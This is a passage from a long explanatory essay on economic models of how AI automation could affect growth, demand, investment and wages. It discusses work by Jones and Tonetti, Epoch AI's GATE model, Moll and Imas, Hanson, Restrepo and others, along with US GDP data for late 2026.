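Each of these gains happens only once. After the nine tasks become unlimited, better machines for them add nothing, and output grows only as fast as people improve at the tenth. If people get 0.5 percent more productive at it each year, output per worker grows 0.5 percent a year. But a one-time gain can keep growth high for a long time. A hundredfold rise over 30 years is growth of 16.6 percent a year, which would transform any country.

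Growth can also continue as long as machines keep taking over parts of the remaining work. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a rate x each year, and workers keep moving to the tasks that remain, output grows at a rate of x/(1−σ). To grow by 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, the economy would have to halve the remaining human tasks every 5.3 years if the elasticity σ is 0.5, or every 3.8 years if it is 0.3. This is a best case because it assumes that machines cost nothing.

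### Jones's example of unlimited software

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, and in slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones calculates that having unlimited software today would make the country only about 2 percent richer. The formula comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), which he wrote with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of spending, making it free and unlimited multiplies output by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With s at 2 percent, output rises by 2 percent if σ is 0.5, by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3, and by 6 percent if it is 0.75.

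Automating much larger parts of the economy also brings modest gains. About two thirds of US output goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work. At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 18 percent. In the published version of Jones's essay, cognitive work is half of all inputs, and replacing it raises output by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist. The formula gives 19 percent only if the elasticity is about 0.2. At 0.3 the gain would be 35 percent, and at 0.5 output would double.

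These examples assume that every worker and machine stays in place, so they correspond to the smaller gains in the table above. That assumption is reasonable in the software example but not in the one covering all cognitive work, since millions of office workers would look for other jobs. If they all moved into manual work and were as productive as the people already doing it, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent instead of 18 percent. The software example also counts only work that software already does. Unlimited software written by AI would take over many tasks that people do now, so the 2 percent figure illustrates how weak links work but does not estimate AI's effect.

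Spending on computers is good evidence that the elasticity is below one. When it is, a good that becomes very plentiful receives a smaller share of income, because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income going to computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent. In his essay, Jones adds that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

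Jones and Tonetti base their value for the elasticity between tasks (σ) on studies of how easily companies replace labour with capital. One survey of these studies supports an average of 0.3, while two more recent studies give 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ, because companies that seem to substitute capital for labour may partly be automating new tasks. They set σ at 0.3, which is defensible but lower than the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use.

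Jones also warns that weak links could make AI more dangerous even as they delay its benefits. Someone who used AI to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory would need to damage only one essential link to do great harm.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti tested the task model on the history of the US economy. They studied total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of additional labour and capital. In their model,

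productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline combines improvements in people's abilities with every other source of productivity growth, such as better products. The last term is the extra growth from using machines, which improve faster than people. It applies only to capital's share of income, because that share measures how much of the economy's work machines do.

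Automating a task does not raise productivity at first, because a company switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. For example, if a machine replaces a worker at $30 an hour and its cost then falls by 3.6 percent a year, the same work costs less than $15 an hour after 20 years.

To apply the equation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over in each period. No statistical agency records this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry they studied, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far companies had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in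 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took on 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

The method also assumes that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, which holds that machines tend to find easy what people find hard, such as complex calculation, and struggle with things people find easy, such as walking. If so, companies first automate the tasks in which human labour is least productive and therefore most expensive.

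Productivity in private business grew 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the baseline contributed at most −0.1 percent, and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Weighted by capital's average share of 35 percent, that gap accounts for essentially all the growth.

They then imagined that companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the same rate, but only at the tasks they already did. These tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, compared with 42 percent in reality, and further improvements would have added almost nothing. At least 87 percent of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened. Productivity would have risen by 12 percent at most, instead of about 2.4-fold. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed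 57 percent of later growth in car manufacturing and about half in retail and software.

The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the elasticity and the measurements. It falls to 57 percent if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if it is 0.5, meaning that productivity would have declined. If automation proceeded at only half the rate ChatGPT estimated, machines would need to have improved only 0.1 points faster than people, and the method could not show that automation mattered much. Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and an earlier draft described it as the weak link in their results. The estimate has also changed between versions. The January draft attributed essentially all productivity growth to automation, while a summary of a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's share of past economic growth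 at around half.

The qualitative result is more certain than the number. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below one, improving machines that are confined to a fixed set of tasks soon stops adding to growth. On this view, AI will raise growth mainly by taking over new tasks, and much less by getting better at those it already does well.

### Jones and Tonetti's two simulations

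To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research, which produces ideas that make machines better at every task and people 0.5 percent better each year. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback loop a flywheel.

They ran the model with two sets of assumptions. In one, the historical pattern of American private business continues. In the other, AI makes machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

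| | Continuation of the past | Break with the past |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060 |

The infinity is a mathematical singularity, which occurs only if no task permanently requires people. Its date marks roughly when machines in the model have taken over every weak link. Growth in this simulation also starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the historical US rate, so the simulation assumes a jump in growth that no earlier technology produced.

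Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation under three assumptions about the long run. If people always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent, the rate at which people improve. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes, as it does in many of the models that *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews. In the intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If the past pattern continues, all three growth paths look almost the same for the next 75 years. So if automation stays slow, growth this century hardly depends on whether machines ever do the last few tasks.

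For the intermediate case, Jones and Tonetti calculate the strength of the flywheel, Φ, which plays much the same role as r in software research. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. If Φ is below one, growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. The slow simulation has a Φ of 0.95, so with population growing 1 percent a year, its growth rate reaches 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time. The fast simulation has a Φ of 2.06.

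The slow simulation is therefore close to the border between steady and explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ as (0.5 + x/(1−σ))/3, where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, σ is the elasticity, and 3 is total economic growth. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5, with x still at 1.7, would raise Φ from about 1 to 1.3. Growth would then eventually explode even if automation never went faster than in the past. The data can't distinguish between these elasticities, so whether growth would explode in the very long run remains uncertain.

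In the January draft, the slow simulation put output 4 percent above its old trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060. The March version, which supplies the figures in the table, lowered the 2060 gain to 13 percent. Jones's slides from May put it at 15 percent and show faster growth in the fast simulation, at 13 percent in 2040. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, a later draft has the same 13 percent growth and an elasticity of 0.2. The revisions have barely changed the slow simulation, but modest changes in the assumptions make a large difference to the fast one.

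Jones sums up his view in the slides by saying that growth could "explode — but slowly". He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

A model from Epoch AI gives much faster growth even though it also has bottlenecks. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, simulates investment in chips and algorithms, the automation that results, and the effect on the economy. Its default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), world output in GATE may grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of economically useful tasks. For growth above 30 percent, AI must be able to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of those tasks.

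Potlogea and Ho considered these results too aggressive, so they added three forces that might restrain growth: AI developers capture only part of the value they create and so invest less, investors are unsure whether AI will ever get beyond 30 percent of tasks, and workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their 20th-century peak. Growth becomes explosive around full automation.

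Growth is so fast because companies can add AI workers by buying chips and improving algorithms. In the model, investors have a strong incentive to fund this because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and AI could eventually do their work.

GATE's timing is much less believable than its account of bottlenecks. With its default settings, the model gives growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and they can't fully explain why actual investment was so much lower. GATE leaves out the slow spread of new technology through the economy and the robots needed for manual work, both of which would delay growth. But it also leaves out general productivity growth and a runaway improvement in AI software, which would speed growth up. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it doesn't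 make sense to be confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

### Why the forecasts differ

The percentages in the two models measure different things. Jones and Tonetti count all the tasks that machines have taken over, including those automated long before computers, so the economy in their model was already 81 percent automated in 2023. GATE's percentage is the share of labour tasks that AI could do. If AI took over 40 percent of the work people still did in 2023, Jones and Tonetti's measure would rise only from 81 to about 89 percent. That would take 30 years at the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, or 12 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent. In GATE's default simulation, AI reaches the 40 percent mark within a few years.

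The next table shows how much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the speed of automation. It gives average annual growth while machines take over 40 percent of the work people do now. The figures are for the task model's best case, in which machine work is free and all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

| Elasticity | Over 30 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
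| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 2.5% | 16% |
| 0.61 (GATE) | 4.4% | 30% |

Changing the elasticity roughly doubles growth, but changing the speed of automation raises it more than sixfold. Someone who accepts Jones and Tonetti's elasticity can therefore still expect very fast growth if automation is about to speed up.

Several critics expect this. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that the building blocks of Jones and Tonetti's model would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to decades in which AI hardly mattered, and Coey doubts that relationships from that period will hold when AI can search the scientific literature and help choose experiments. This objection is serious because the data for most industries end in 2017, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the new rate of automation.

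Coey also points out that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks together, whereas companies have the strongest incentive to automate the tasks that are holding them back. But companies had the same incentive in the past, so the historical rate of automation already reflects it. The point matters only if AI makes research aimed at those tasks more effective. Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model as well. The model's machines can already replace people completely within a task, so digital workers would change the result mainly by taking over many tasks at once.

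The model does not include a separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Davidson and co-authors found that fast enough automation of research can in principle overcome bottlenecks, but leaving out the loop matters less in a world without an intelligence explosion.

Bayesian Investor attributes the whole disagreement to different expectations about robots. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation implies that machines won't match people at general labour until the 2040s or later, whereas Bayesian Investor expects such robots around 2030 and economic growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It argues that AI has learned to transfer skills between tasks, so it won't have to take over the remaining tasks one at a time. Energy and other physical limits, rather than human labour, would then hold back growth.

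2030 looks too early because few general-purpose robots do industrial work yet, and factories would need years to make enough of them. Jones's example of a slow transition is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US military's research agency in 2005. But the critic is right that one general-purpose robot could remove many weak links at about the same time, which a smooth rate of automation fitted to decades of specialised machines can't capture.

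Economists disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about when it will arrive. Karger and colleagues found that differing views of these effects explain most of the disagreement among the experts they surveyed. News of better AI models may therefore do little to bring experts' forecasts together, while data on how quickly companies hand over whole tasks to AI would help more.

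### Whether some tasks stay human for good

In KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, draws on the history of innovation to argue that automation never takes over everything and always creates new bottlenecks that only people can resolve. Charles Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

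Past experience is weaker evidence here than it is about speed, because no earlier machine could learn new jobs in general. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) examines what would make a physical task permanently human. In the economist Pascual Restrepo's original model, computing power can replace any kind of human work at a finite cost. As computing grows, machines eventually take over every task that could limit growth, and wages come to depend on the cost of the computing that replaces people.

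Bara divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and assumes that physical work needs far more computing. Let α be the computing needed to replace an hour of a person's work and L the hours of work that a task requires each year. Machines can take over the whole task once the economy has αL of computing available for it. People keep an essential physical task permanently only if computing power stops growing before it reaches αL, or if no amount of computing is enough. Otherwise, a high computing requirement delays automation but doesn't prevent it.

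In Bara's numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by 22 percent a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years but all the physical work only after 92. These dates mean little, because Bara starts with a world total of 10²² operations a year but cites an estimate that AI chips can perform about that many every second. Correcting this cuts the wait for physical automation from 92 years to about six. However, the example covers only about half a million workers, and a realistic workforce would need far more computing. Computing is also only part of the cost of physical work.

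Growth also depends heavily on whether the elasticity is exactly one or below one. Bara sets it at one, so growth equals (1−β) times the growth of computing plus β times the growth of human work, where β is the importance of physical tasks. If β were 0.5 and the workforce stayed constant and got no more productive, the economy would grow by about 10 percent a year for as long as computing grew at 22 percent, even though people did all the physical work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a permanent human task eventually reduces growth to 0.5 percent, because the elasticity is below one and cheap computing can't keep making up for scarce human work.

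Growth also depends on which tasks stay human. Bayesian Investor accepts that something may prevent the automation of dementia care or professional sport, but argues that industry can expand without either. Binder's fastest-growing economy drops restaurants for the same reason. People would still want care and entertainment, however, and as manufactured goods became cheaper, they would spend more of their income on services that only other people could provide, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. If the remaining human tasks were ones that consumers value but factories don't need, measured economic growth could slow while the output of steel, energy and robots continued to double every year or two.

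## Why adoption, demand and investment might lag behind capability

Machines that can do nearly all work could still change output slowly if companies take decades to adopt them or can't sell what they make. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they think AI's abilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in rich countries within 10 to 15 years. They have bet money on a related prediction. They regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

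Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, because automation removes labour as a constraint. But they argue that double-digit growth in practice needs five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on whatever is automated, buyers for the output and companies willing to invest, no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value, and automated research that makes technology improve explosively.

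Delay makes it much harder to reach a given level of wealth by a given date. To grow tenfold in 15 years, an economy has to average 16.6 percent growth a year, but if growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it has to average almost 25 percent for the next ten.

### Fast automation across the economy

The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Robin Hanson, who argued that machines could bring a sudden jump in the growth rate, writes in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* that steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to pay off because companies had to reorganise their work and buy complementary equipment. A company that uses AI to write reports in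 minutes gains little if its managers still take a month to act on them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University apply this reasoning to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that its transformative effects will take decades, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* recounts. New AI methods, useful products and widespread adoption advance at different speeds, so rapid progress in the laboratory is weak evidence of how quickly the other two will follow. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they do not mean that AI will be unimportant. In a September 2025 follow-up, they added that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable either.

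The comparison with electricity is imperfect because AI that could do the work of an engineer or a management consultant could help companies reorganise around it. AI that matched a skilled employee could also take over an existing job with fewer changes to the rest of the company. Companies can rent AI over the internet, whereas factories had to wait for power lines. Adoption in offices could therefore take much less than 38 years. The historical pattern is a better guide where a company also needs new buildings, official permission or its customers' trust.

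Many such organisations are in sectors that the economist Tyler Cowen doesn't expect to adopt AI quickly or use well. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he argues that Baumol's cost disease has already shifted a large part of American output into these inefficient sectors, which the government runs or subsidises. He also told The Economist that stronger AI makes the weaknesses of everything else more limiting (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025). His examples include energy, regulation, human stupidity and sluggish institutions.

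Cowen expects these human bottlenecks to limit AI to raising annual growth from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After 15 years, the economy would be only about 8 percent larger than without AI. His account of slow institutions is convincing, but his growth estimate is a judgement that doesn't follow from it. Half a percentage point seems low for machines that can do most jobs, even if hospitals and government offices are slow to use them.

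Regulation could delay adoption even where companies are eager, for example by requiring a licensed person to approve each diagnosis or building plan. Regulation is one of nine objections to explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine in the paper behind Epoch AI's review. Others include production bottlenecks, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI do what its developers intend. They conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

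The usual reply to the argument from regulation is that countries compete. The economist Philip Trammell of Epoch AI argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that once robots do every job better than people, some jurisdiction will eventually let them work freely. Even then, the effect on world output could take a while to appear. If a country with 1 percent of world output grew by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, it would take about ten years to reach 10 percent of world output. Trammell also finds it entirely plausible that slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation could hold growth back for two or three decades. He thinks growth may eventually become far faster than anything Moll and Imas discuss, but his view is compatible with theirs for the next 15 years.

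Institutions have sometimes adapted quickly. Tamay Besiroglu points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. They could import machines and copy methods that already worked elsewhere. The first countries to build a robot economy would have nobody to copy, though capable AI might work out some of the methods for them.

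### Continued spending on what machines make

Economists who study AI concentrate on how much more the economy could produce. The economist Diane Coyle observes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that few of them ask what the extra productivity will be for. The answer matters for growth statistics because statisticians weight each good by its share of spending. If a good accounts for 20 percent of spending, making 1 percent more of it adds 0.2 percent to total consumption.

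Suppose machines take over industries that receive half of all spending, and output there grows by 19 percent a year while output in the rest of the economy grows by 1 percent. Total growth starts at 10 percent. But if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the machine-made goods' share of spending shrinks as they become plentiful. The share would fall to about 31 percent after five years and 16 percent after ten, and total growth would slow to 6.5 percent and then about 4 percent. To keep growth in double digits, machines would have to improve ever faster or keep moving into the rest of the economy.

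Agriculture has followed this path, employing 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and under 2 percent today, according to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Imas expects spending to move next towards what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, care, hospitality and live performance. Customers there pay partly for a person's involvement.

Imas has tested part of this idea in experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that he and Kristóf Madarász found people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical good when they learned that a random group of others could not buy it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, he found that this premium fell by half when a machine had made the good. People evidently value exclusivity, and AI involvement makes a product seem less exclusive. The experiments don't show what share of their income people would spend on human work in a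 much richer economy, and growth depends on that share.

Some things will also stay scarce whatever machines can do, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts. Trammell estimates a chance of about one in three that something in fixed supply permanently limits growth before the growth rate has risen more than tenfold. But he argues that an economy whose measured growth is slow for this reason can still be very prosperous. In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. As people get enough to eat, they spend more of their money on music, and measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent, even though they have as much food as they would have had without the quartet, and music as well.

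The best reply to Moll and Imas's second condition is that if spending moves away from machine-made goods, growth in gross domestic product (GDP) will slow, but the machines' capacity to produce may keep growing as fast as ever. If a government banned the quartets, measured growth would eventually return to 5 percent, though people would be worse off. Similarly, Trammell argues that if scarce beaches and artefacts were all that held back growth in a fully automated economy, banning their rental would make GDP explode again.

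### Buyers and investors

A more serious possibility is that people want the goods but can't afford them. Imas illustrates this with a parable in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. On an island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment that belongs to ten owners. When nets begin to catch fish on their own, all the workers move to picking coconuts, and everyone can be better off. When machines pick the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the owners together buy 200 items. The machines could supply 10,000, so nobody has a reason to run most of them or build more.

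Imas turns the parable into a simple model in which sales determine output. He assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents. People also buy a baseline amount of goods that depends on prices rather than income. If workers receive a share s of income, output is

Y = baseline / (1 − 0.9s − 0.2(1 − s))

With a labour share of 60 percent and a baseline of 38, output is 100. In Imas's example, AI cuts prices by 30 percent and reduces the labour share to 5 percent. The baseline rises only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 52. The table applies the same formula to less extreme cases.

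| Labour share | Output if baseline is 40 | Output if it rises by half, to 57 | Output if it doubles, to 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 105 | 150 | 200 |
| 45% | 82 | 118 | 157 |
| 30% | 68 | 97 | 129 |
| 5% | 52 | 75 | 99 |

At a labour share of 45 percent, the level in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output falls unless cheaper goods raise baseline consumption by at least 28 percent. At a labour share of 5 percent, baseline consumption has to double to keep output from falling. Owners could instead make up the difference by spending more, but with a baseline of 40, they would have to spend about 58 cents of each extra dollar rather than 20.

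Wealthy owners may well find things to buy. Imas notes that the price of artificial light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and lighting became a tiny part of the economy because people need only so much of it. But people went on to buy air conditioning, foreign travel and video games, which earlier generations had not imagined. Wealthy owners might similarly spend heavily on life extension or virtual reality.

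Owners' savings can also pay for investment, which the simplest version of the model leaves out. Imas adds it in a second version, where companies at first invest 15 percent of output. To keep output at 100 after wages collapse, they would have to invest more than half of it. He considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects, and calculates that output would instead fall to about 37, with companies still investing about 15 percent of it. Normally, interest rates would fall until companies borrowed the extra savings, but rates can't go far below zero.

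An industrial explosion would create many projects to invest in. Binder's robot economy reinvests half or more of its output in mines, power stations and factories, and orders for these could replace workers' spending for years. But when he estimates that a robot pays for itself in six weeks, he values its work at $30 an hour, the wage of the person it replaces. That price holds only if somebody still wants to buy the work. As robots became plentiful, the price would fall, and investors who saw no eventual buyers for consumer goods, weapons or anything else would stop building. So investment can replace consumption for as long as investors expect demand to return in some form.

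Falling wages could also reduce growth by reducing savings. Imas describes a model by the economist Seth Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, in which people work when young and live on their savings when old. Longer-lasting software at first raises demand for programmers, but the stock of old code eventually competes with them. Their wages fall, they save less, and the economy can't replace its machines. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent, then drops to 4.2 percent below its starting point, while the capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. If people save much more of their wages, the same technology leaves them permanently better off.

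The two models predict trouble for nearly opposite reasons, too much saving in one and too little in the other. Imas doubts that either would shrink a real economy, because the labour share would probably fall gradually, people would find new things to want, and governments would respond before output collapsed, perhaps by giving citizens a share of the income from capital. He expects weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. This seems right for a gradual transition, but a very fast one would leave less time for these adjustments.

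### Cyber incidents that destroy economic value

AI that can do a programmer's work can also find and exploit weaknesses in software, and the more an economy relies on automated systems, the more an attack can interrupt. Jones's point about weak links applies, since an attacker needs to disable only one essential system. Ordinary mistakes could also do damage. The economist Servaas Storm expects AI to disappoint partly because it generates errors, security risks and brittle code that people must find and repair. He warns that such faults could destroy a business if they affect its most critical operations.

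Damage from attacks would have to take a larger share of output every year to keep growth low for long. If attacks destroyed 3 percent of output every year, the economy would be 3 percent smaller than otherwise but would grow just as fast after the first year. Theft mostly moves money from one owner to another, so it has little direct effect on GDP, and spending on repairs adds to GDP. Attacks would do more lasting harm to growth if they frightened companies into postponing automation or disconnecting their systems from one another.

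Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do and to rewrite old software. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more. This condition is the hardest of the five to estimate because one very large incident could matter more than all the smaller ones together.

### Automated research

A technology that merely spreads through the economy raises growth only until everyone has it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example. Electric lighting left output per hour permanently higher, but it stopped adding to growth once the market was saturated. Inventions such as the dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, because the dynamo made many further inventions possible and the microscope improved research. If AI's only effect were to raise output per hour by a third over ten years, it would add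 almost three percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards.

Automated research could keep growth high by continually supplying new technologies, but more researchers may not mean proportionally more discoveries. In a 2017 working paper that The Economist quotes, Philippe Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where AI might improve the fishermen without changing what is in the pond. Trammell adds that some research may have to proceed one step at a time, however many robots are available. More robots would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years, for example. Any resulting drug then needs approval from regulators and doctors willing to prescribe it, so slow adoption also limits the gains from research.

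Yet double-digit growth may not need automated research. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could then build more machines, whereas automating research alone might not. Binder gets his rapid doublings with existing technology. Moll and Imas's own textbook model can produce a short-term growth explosion through the same basic mechanism, capital replacing labour. Research would matter mainly for making robots capable enough and for how long fast growth lasted.

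If each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance of holding and all were independent, the chance that all five held would be 17 percent. Without the condition on research, it would be 24 percent. But the conditions depend on one another. AI good enough to automate most jobs quickly would probably also be good at research and at defending software, which raises the chance that several conditions hold together. It would also cut wages sooner, however, which would make the demand problem worse.

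### What the figures for late 2026 can show

The US economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months, a pace that would produce 4.3 percent growth if it lasted a full year. Growth had been much weaker in the previous three quarters, starting with an annualised 0.2 percent at the end of 2025, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The economy grew by only about 2.2 percent over the four quarters.

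Quarterly figures also change as more data arrive. The government first put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. It had raised its estimate of second-quarter growth to 2.2 percent, from 1.5 percent in an earlier Bureau of Economic Analysis release. Chinn (2026) reported in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* that a running estimate for the final quarter of 2026 pointed to 2.9 percent in late November. Even growth of 4.3 percent is not unprecedented. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, growth reached about 5 percent a year in the late 1990s, when broadband internet was spreading.

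AI contributed to the strong quarter, mostly through construction and equipment. In the first estimate, business investment grew at an annualised 12.7 percent, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 percent (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Consumer spending grew at 3.8 percent, so demand showed no sign of collapsing. Housing investment fell by 3.3 percent as data centres displaced home building.

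A data centre adds to GDP while companies are building it, whether or not its computers ever do anything useful. The investment figures measure what companies expect from AI more than what AI has achieved. They also overstate the direct benefit to the United States, because many of the chips come from abroad. An imported chip counts as investment, but statisticians subtract it as an import, so it adds to the GDP of the country that made it and not to American GDP. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said in October that AI spending was keeping world growth near 3 percent and that Asian hardware makers were gaining the most (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*).

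Productivity is a better measure of what AI has achieved, since it compares output with the hours people work. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is an ordinary rate for the United States, so AI has not yet had a large effect on measured productivity. The rate could be ordinary because AI will never do much for most companies, or because they are still learning to use it. Productivity figures from the early years of electricity would have been ambiguous in the same way.

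GDP may also miss much of what AI does. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025, and that this output, adjusted for quality, was growing roughly 27-fold a year. GDP includes what customers spend on AI computing, but it can miss that each dollar buys far more computing as chips become more efficient (Conversable Economist, 2026). The 27-fold figure does not measure benefit either, because 27 times as much AI output is rarely 27 times as useful.

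Some benefits involve no payment. If a family uses a free chatbot to prepare its tax return instead of hiring an accountant, the accountant's fee disappears from GDP, although the family has the same tax return and more money. Trammell describes GDP-B, a project that tries to measure these gains by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a free product. Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to start separate accounts for AI now. These would track how fast the supply of AI is growing, but economists would still need surveys like GDP-B's to find out what AI is worth to its users.

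## Wages and jobs when machines can do most work

Most people live mainly on their wages, so what AI does to pay matters more to them than what it does to GDP. Machines raise the pay of people whose work they complement. A crane lets the same crew put up more floors, so each builder is worth more to the employer. But a machine that can do a person's whole job puts a ceiling on pay, because no employer will pay $30 an hour for work that a machine does equally well for $5. Over the past two centuries, average wages have risen despite enormous advances in automation. But AGI and capable robots could do nearly every job from start to finish, which would put that ceiling on almost everyone's pay.

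### Hanson's model of wages that rise and then fall

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) combines both effects in a simple growth model. Labour can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. While those machines cost more than people, nobody builds any, and wages rise in step with output per head. But computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually an intelligent machine costs no more than a person. Investors build as many as they can profitably use, and a person can earn only what such a machine earns. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, which Hanson assumed would halve every two years.

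Economic growth jumps from 4.3 percent a year to a continuous rate of 45 percent, enough to double output every 18 months. People who own a fixed share of all capital grow richer at the same rate, but wages could fall too low to live on.

In a more realistic version, machines take over jobs one at a time, beginning with those in which people have the smallest advantage. The wage then equals the price of a computer's work multiplied by people's advantage in the next job that machines will take. Suppose this advantage triples as machines go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent. Hanson calculated that this shift could take four years if output per head grew by 22 percent a year. Computer prices would fall to a quarter of their old level in that time, so wages would fall by about 25 percent, even though output per head more than doubled.

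### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more hopeful about wages, though not about labour's share of income. In his model, which Bara adapted, AI can eventually do any work given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit.

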